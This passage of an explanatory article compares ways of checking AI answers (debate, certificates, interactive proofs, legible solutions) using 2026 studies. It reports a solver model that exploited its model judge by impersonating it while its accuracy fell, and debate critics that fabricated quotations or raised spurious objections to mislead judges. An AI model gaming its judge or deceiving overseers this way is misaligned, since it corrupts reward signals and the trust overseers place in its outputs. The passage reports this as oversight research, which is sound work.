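In the 2026 study, debate was less helpful to language-model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, possibly by chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The stronger models had probably already learned many of the facts, so they had little to gain.

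### A judge that reasons less well

None of these judges had to follow a long chain of reasoning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) comes closer to testing that, although its judge is also a model. The Google DeepMind team trained a language model to solve competition-style maths problems without using the known answers. A weaker model judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the solver model also played a critic, which got the remaining share. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

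Without the critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. About a third of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge in around 90 per cent of its solutions. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without, and stayed near its peak. Training on the known answers gave 77.3 per cent. The stability matters more than the small gain at the peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

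When the critic's replies could be any length, it won almost every debate by writing a great deal, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. Against an even weaker judge, which had to answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. A person with no training in maths would probably also struggle to spot an invented flaw, and the experiment doesn't show whether a reply from the solver would be enough to help them.

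Kenton and colleagues also describe less favourable results from other work in 2026. Wells and colleagues found that debate training raised accuracy on easier maths problems, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition seems easy to meet when the judge is a non-expert, but a non-expert is also less able to tell a good critic from a bad one.

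### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the reader must be able to do | What the reader still takes on trust | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Carry out a short, fixed check | That the check is the right one for the claim | Exact problems such as factorisation |
| Interactive proof | Ask random questions and follow the protocol exactly | That the prover can't see or predict the random choices | Exact problems, where a mathematical proof limits the error rate |
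| Training for readable solutions | Follow each step and notice a mistake | That training on problems with known answers carries over to this one | Grade-school maths, with 75 people in the main test |
| Debate | Decide which side is right about the disputed point | That the opponent would find and expose any flaw | Questions about hidden stories and unfamiliar or controversial claims, with human and model judges; maths, with a model judge |

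The first two methods rely less on the reader's judgement, but they apply only to questions that someone has stated exactly. Debate and training for readable solutions apply to far more of the questions people ask a language model, but neither has a guarantee that holds for a human reader.

### Checking a result without understanding it

The colour-blind person can become almost certain that the two balls are different colours without learning which is red or what the difference looks like. Cryptographers design some interactive proofs to have this effect. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns only that a statement is true, so someone can prove that they know a password without revealing it.

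Certificates can be nearly as uninformative. Multiplying 89 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,633, but it doesn't help a person find the factors of 8,639, which are 53 and 163. Similarly, a judge who settles a debate by checking step 618 of a 1,000-step argument may have good grounds for accepting its conclusion without knowing what the other steps are.

The solution about Shawna's father is different, because anyone who follows it can also work out how old he would be if Aliya were 4. It is easy to check and explains the result, but it need not faithfully describe the process that produced the result. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as whether a reader can verify a solution, however the model arrived at it, and Kim and Lee's translator writes its version after another model has found the answer.

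The debate experiments mostly measure whether judges pick the right answer, but Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had read to a related question. For example, a judge might believe that supersonic airliners never existed, read a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s, and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People given a new question like this got 58.4 per cent right, which was not significantly better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carries over, because people scored almost the same on the original questions, at 57.6 per cent. But the margin of error on that comparison is about 14 points either way, so the benefit could have carried over completely or hardly at all. Even clear evidence that it carried over would show little understanding, since a judge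 could answer the accident question just by learning from the debate that supersonic airliners once carried passengers.
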